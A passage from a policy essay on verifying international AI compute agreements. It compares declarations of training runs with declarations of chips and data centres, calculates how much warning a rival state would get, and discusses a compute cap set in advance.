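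This kind of bargain is easier to sign because nobody stops working, so a deceived party has nothing to restart. But a promise to declare training runs is a conduct pledge. If the rule required 30 days' notice, an honest state with 100,000 H100s would give its rival 59 days' warning before a run of 10²⁶ operations ended. If the state cheated and gave no notice, its rival would have only the 29 days of the run itself to discover it. At a site twelve times as large, the run would take two and a half days.

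A rival would learn more about the future from declarations of chips and construction. If B declares a data centre when work begins and takes 12 months to finish it, A has a year to object or to build its own. An undeclared site, like an undeclared missile, would itself be a violation, so A could act as soon as it found one.

Without a cap on computing power, though, each later warning would leave less time to respond. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a state with a constant share will have 6.8 times as much after two years, and the 29-day run will take about four days. IFP argues that little is lost by preparing if the danger proves small, and preparing would give engineers time to make detection faster. But limits that start only after a threshold is crossed may start when build times are at their shortest. The parties could agree now on the cap that would apply at that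 point. If they set it at today's level and the threshold was crossed in two years, they would have to give up about 85 percent of the computing power they had by then.
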